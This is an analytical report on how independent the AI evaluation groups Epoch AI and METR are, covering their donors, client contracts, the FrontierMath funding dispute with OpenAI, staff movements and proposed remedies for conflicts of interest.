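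The OECD has a wider membership but collects less technical data of its own. It tracks AI incidents mainly through news reports, and it runs a voluntary scheme in which companies describe how they manage risks. Neither would reveal an error in Epoch's estimate of a model's training compute. The OECD has mostly relayed other people's forecasts of the supply of training data.

Mandatory reporting could provide the most independent check on compute estimates. A developer notifying the European Commission about a large model works from its own records, so its figure should be much more precise than an outside estimate. The developer may interpret the rules in its own favor, but it knows which chips it used, so it won't repeat Epoch's mistakes about them.

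The public may never see most of these figures, because companies treat them as trade secrets. The Commission could still publish how far they typically differ from Epoch's estimates, without naming any model. Users of Epoch's database would then know how large its errors are and whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

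## Money, staff and social ties: how independent the trackers are

Epoch and METR both get most of their funding from grants, recruit from the same small field as the companies they study, and need those companies' cooperation for part of their work. If these ties give both organizations a reason to make the same error, comparing their findings can't reveal it. Some critics accuse them of serving the companies, and others accuse them of serving people who want the companies to slow down.

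A tracker can lose its independence in several ways. A donor can threaten to stop funding it. An evaluator can hope for a job at the company under study, or be married to someone who has a role there. A contract can let a company delay or remove findings. A funder can decide which questions researchers study without interfering with any results. This influence is the hardest to detect because all the published numbers may be correct. A tracker can be strict about one of these problems and lax about another. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it let Anthropic redact most of its best evidence.

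### Epoch's donors and clients

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more on its website, with amounts for all but a grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. By October 2026, the stated amounts totaled $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, had given $47.8 million of that. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had given $600,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes his money, had given another $646,000.

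About 93% of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch is general support, which Epoch can spend on any research it likes. Most of the rest, $2.74 million, is for a public data center tracker, so the foundation has some say in which data exists. The latest grant alone would cover four and a half years of spending at Epoch's 2025 rate. If Epoch already has that money, it could publish something its main donor dislikes and keep operating for years. But its managers also know that the foundation will decide on the next grant, and no other donor on the list gives nearly as much.

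Epoch names its larger clients but not what they pay. Four of them are AI companies.

| Company | Work that Epoch lists |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024–25); a data audit of FrontierMath and a verifier for its set of open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
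| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the hedge fund Bridgewater and an investment arm of Sequoia Capital have also hired Epoch. Without knowing the fees, outsiders can't tell whether AI companies supply 1% or 20% of Epoch's income.

Before taking on a client, Epoch considers whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidize clients. These rules are sensible, but editorial independence is only one of six questions Epoch weighs, so it could make exceptions. Its promise to disclose industry sponsorship and data access, which came out of the dispute over FrontierMath, is firmer.

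Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, reasoning that they would bring in more money in the futures where its work matters most. This creates a conflict of interest because investors read Epoch's research. Many newspapers forbid business reporters to own shares in the companies they cover. The temptation to slant a report is small, since one report would hardly move a diversified portfolio. But Epoch could easily remove the conflict, and it doesn't state how much it has invested.

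### METR's donors and free model access

METR hasn't accepted money from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

METR's summary of the rule mentions employees but not investors. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from him for METR in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including $428,000 in matching funds. That equals about 4% of METR's 2024 income, so METR could manage without it. But the grant shows that a ban on company money still lets in money from people who own part of a company.

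METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR names these supporters but doesn't publish how much each gives, so outsiders can't calculate each donor's share of its funding. They can do this for Epoch, which is less strict than METR about whose money it accepts.

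Gyges argues that Coefficient Giving funds METR indirectly, though METR doesn't list it as a funder. Coefficient Giving had funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from that program. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that METR would receive the money, but admits having no proof. The personal connections are easier to establish. Gyges says Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

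AI companies also give METR what it calls "significant" free tokens, meaning free use of their models. Barnes said several companies provided this access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

Gyges objects that accepting millions of dollars' worth of tokens is no different from accepting cash, because tokens are the main thing these companies sell. That is slightly overstated, since METR can't pay salaries in tokens. If the companies stopped supplying them, METR's research would become more expensive, but the organization would survive. METR depends much more on access to unreleased models, which it couldn't buy elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate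 or depend on it financially or operationally. METR would have a hard time meeting the operational requirement at any AI company whose internal models it studies.

In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR said that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges praises METR's candor but compares it to an accountant, who generally couldn't audit people they had lived with or dated. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic entirely.

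### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The best-documented conflict of interest at a tracker concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the arrangement. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch had approached several other funders, before OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owns the problems and has most of the solutions. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

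Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It needed the company's permission to do so and had asked for it, but hadn't yet received it. At the time, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI presented o3, which scored just over 25%. Epoch, which had received permission shortly before, thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper that day. It still didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers.

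A contractor for Epoch argued in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, that contributors should have been told their work might help make AI more capable. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote that six mathematicians who contributed had told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's special access and would have reconsidered taking part. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized.

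Besiroglu and Epoch AI differed slightly on what the contract allowed. In a reply reposted by the Chinese news site NetEase, Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding. He thought Epoch should have insisted on telling contributors. Epoch later wrote that the agreement had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. In that case, Epoch, rather than OpenAI, was responsible for not telling every mathematician at least that much.

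OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. As a safeguard, Besiroglu also cited a "holdout" set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. The project's lead mathematician then pointed out that this set didn't exist yet. Epoch was still finishing the set when it published its clarification. The set was to have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

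OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, well under half the December figure. Differences between the two tests could explain the gap, which many readers took as a sign of cheating. The released o3 was a different version of the model, Epoch used a larger, updated set of problems, and OpenAI may have let the earlier version use far more computation on each problem. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released version would probably have done well on the problems whose solutions it had seen, so the low score is, if anything, weak evidence against that kind of cheating.

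A company that has the answers can also gain without training on them, by testing several versions of a model on the problems during development and keeping whichever does best. OpenAI could do this with FrontierMath, but its competitors couldn't because Epoch wasn't allowed to give them the problems. No one has shown that OpenAI did this, and a good score obtained this way might still reflect real skill. But the score would slightly overstate the model's ability, and readers who didn't know about the arrangement had no reason to discount it.

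The holdout set can catch only cheating that raises scores by a large amount. Suppose a model honestly solves 25% of the other 250 problems. On 50 equally difficult ones, chance alone could easily put its score between about 12% and 38%. If a developer's access raised its model's score by five percentage points, the gain would almost certainly go unnoticed.

For about a month, OpenAI kept its role as a funder of FrontierMath out of Epoch's public account of the benchmark, and the public learned even later who had the answers. OpenAI therefore influenced what Epoch published, but there is no similar evidence that it influenced a score. Epoch's test of o3 went against OpenAI while OpenAI was still a client, and OpenAI has hired Epoch again since. Charities have paid for some newer work on FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving granted $70,000 for improvements, and the Schmidt Sciences grant funded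 a pilot of the open problems.

### Staff who change sides

In April 2025, the month of the o3 test, Besiroglu left Epoch with two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated work environments where AI models can practice jobs, and its stated goal is to automate all work. Friedman, who had funded the FrontierMath pilot, was among the investors.

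The departures upset people who had supported Epoch AI because they feared fast AI progress. In their view, charitable money had trained the founders of a company that meant to speed up that progress. Epoch had never promised to avoid this. It describes its staff as split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and accepts that many of its projects may help advance the field. Its research on how models improve with scale helps forecasters and regulators, but also anyone trying to build a better model.

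A researcher who plans to start a company could steer an employer toward questions that would later help the company. Nobody has shown that the three founders did this. For instance, Besiroglu was a lead author of the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, but the serious objections to that estimate are about its statistics. Outsiders could find those problems by reading the published method, whatever his plans were.

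People also move between AI companies and METR, in both directions. Tom Cunningham came to METR from OpenAI and then worked on METR's four-company risk report, which covered OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the report's checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also points out that one of METR's evaluators in the assessment of Anthropic's research speed was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

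METR used AEF-1, a checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, publishes it. Under AEF-1, an evaluator reports whether any of its staff on the project also work for the company or its direct competitors. This doesn't cover job offers, so METR could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR told readers more than the checklist required.

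METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), has a better test than the checklist. Staff are to write down the full details of a conflict and what the conflicted person contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. Many reasonable people would trust an assessment less if one of its authors hoped to be hired by the company being assessed. How much less depends on what the evaluator did, which the paper doesn't describe. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since either a high or a low estimate could have suited Anthropic.

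Staff also move between the trackers. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a lead author of the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, now works at METR, which used Anthropic's version of that index to judge whether the company was speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt, who published his own estimates of that speedup while at Redwood Research, now works at METR too. Both bring expertise that METR badly needs, but these moves also make it less likely that METR, Epoch and Redwood will notice a mistake they all share.

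### The dispute over effective altruism

These ties became a political problem in September 2026. After Amodei called for evaluators inside every leading company, politicians and executives began to argue over who they should be. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members see advanced AI as a grave danger.

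Curi gave two examples. First, a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. (Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.) Second, an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it doesn't take money from the leading companies, which is true but doesn't address a complaint about marriages and jobs. A spokesperson also said that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation was over. This matters more, because it means the investigator's husband had no seat on the board during the investigation, though it doesn't rule out that he and OpenAI were already discussing one. Even if they were, that wouldn't show that the report was lenient, and outsiders can judge much of it for themselves because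 it has so few important redactions.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a fair explanation of how the ties arose, but it doesn't make them harmless. The same explanation could be given for most industries that ended up with outside regulators.

Other attacks have less to do with the quality of METR's work. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator, objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and likens AI safety groups to what it calls the censorship industry. The chief executive's opinion on immigration has no bearing on whether METR's time horizon estimates are right. The article is useful mainly as an example of how METR can be accused of working for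 both Anthropic and a political movement.

### Which way would the bias run?

Critics accuse the trackers of loyalty to AI companies and of loyalty to activists who want the public to be alarmed. Both groups like evidence that AI models are improving fast, so if either loyalty affected METR's time horizon or Epoch's index, the numbers would come out too high. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't show that the suspected biases cancel out on capabilities. They would conflict only on questions of safety, where companies want reassuring answers and activists want worrying ones.

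The trackers' record on capabilities is fairly good, because they have published findings that make AI progress look slower or less impressive. METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and it corrected a mistake, which lowered its time horizons. Epoch replaced OpenAI's estimate of how fast training compute was growing with a slower one, and in November it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its own staff. An organization set on exaggerating progress could easily have found excuses to leave out any of these. However, in its 2025 submission to the US government, METR stated the time-horizon trend without its main qualifications. If there is a bias toward dramatic results, it is easier to find in what METR told officials than in its measurements.

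METR's safety reviews are harder to interpret. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had miscounted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR disputed the part of Anthropic's case about the early warning threshold but again accepted that the risk was low.

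A captured evaluator wouldn't have written most of this. METR even advises people to read its original February review, which covers Anthropic's report as first written, rather than an updated version that covers the expected corrections. But in both cases METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning and then endorsed the conclusion that mattered most to the company. The risk may really have been low, or METR may be willing to embarrass Anthropic but reluctant to call its models dangerous. Two reviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A review in which METR rejected a company's main conclusion would help a great deal.

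There is no documented case of a donor or client changing a number that Epoch or METR published, but bias from funding may not be visible in any single study. A review that Bak-Coleman links to, by the medical evidence network Cochrane, compared many company-funded drug studies with independent ones and found that the company-funded studies favored the sponsor's product more often. Nobody can make that comparison for AI trackers, because there are only a few of them and they share donors.

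Studies that nobody started are even harder to detect. METR and its supporters worry most about losing control of AI, and METR mostly studies what AI agents can do alone and whether anyone could stop them. Epoch's commissioned work reflects the concerns of developers, power companies and investors. Neither organization has done nearly as much on discrimination by AI systems or on working conditions. These choices are defensible for small organizations, but officials who learn about AI from these two sources will hear a lot about speed and scale and little about harms that don't depend on either.

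Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the charities of BP and Shell investors funded the groups evaluating those companies. The comparison is fair about how the funding looks, but it leaves out part of the donors' motives. An oil investor gains if an evaluator finds oil harmless. Many of the donors behind METR and Epoch have a stake in AI but also fear it, and outsiders can't tell which motive guides a particular grant.

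### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but the present rules for it have gaps. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy that medical journal editors use takes about one. Yet AEF-1 lacks a look-back period, which such policies ordinarily include. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before an author submits a paper. The same rule for AI evaluators would have brought Cunningham's work at OpenAI into the checklist. It might also have covered Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating its GPT-4o model. Bak-Coleman also wants to know about donors' stakes in AI companies, which AEF-1 does not require anyone to disclose. Epoch could disclose its clients' fees, and METR the amounts its donors give, without any new standard.

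Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to judge how much it affected the results. A reader who learns that an evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic can't tell whether METR's estimate of a twofold speedup should be 1.7 or 2.3, and can only trust the whole report a little less.

Recusal deals with a conflict of interest directly, by keeping people who have one out of the decision. American heart associations let a panelist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects, even when the tie is to a competitor of the company whose product is under review. AEF-1 has no equivalent rule. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns its share, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

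METR could easily remove someone who is negotiating for a job at the company under review, and it is hard to see why it didn't. Banning everyone with past ties would be much harder, because METR's technical team is small and few people know how to judge a company's training methods unless they have worked at such a company or alongside its employees. Assigning former OpenAI staff to review Anthropic, and former Anthropic staff to review OpenAI, would conflict with the rule on competitors, at least for anyone who still owned shares.

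Evaluators disagree about whether to take payment from the companies they evaluate. METR refuses it, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, and relies on conflict-of-interest rules to keep the payments from affecting their work. Apollo's approach would let evaluators grow without waiting for donors, but a company that pays an evaluator can choose a more agreeable one next time.

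Pooled funding could avoid this. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the evaluators. Bank supervision already works roughly this way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, but the fees are compulsory and a bank can't switch to a more lenient examiner. Independence depends less on where the money comes from than on who can withdraw it. This applies to Epoch too, since one foundation could end most of its funding. A few more donors of even a quarter of Coefficient Giving's size would make Epoch more independent than another disclosure policy would.

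Governments could also fund the trackers, as Britain and the EU already do on a small scale. That would make the trackers less dependent on a few rich people, but it would also create new risks to their independence. A ministry that funds compute estimates may also be choosing a compute threshold, and an administration that dislikes a finding can cut funding faster than a foundation usually does.

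Accreditation would put someone other than the evaluators in charge of the standard. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum currently write the conditions for their own independence and fill in the checklist themselves. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which METR could do on its own. Contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, have fewer ties to effective altruism, but they need to keep their clients. An accrediting body would have to examine those commercial ties as closely as the social ones to avoid replacing one set of conflicts with another.

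Evaluators need companies to invite them back, and neither openness nor a different donor can remove that need. Bak-Coleman counts it among the things AEF-1 cannot address. Only a law or an enforceable contract could require a company to let an evaluator back in after a harsh report.
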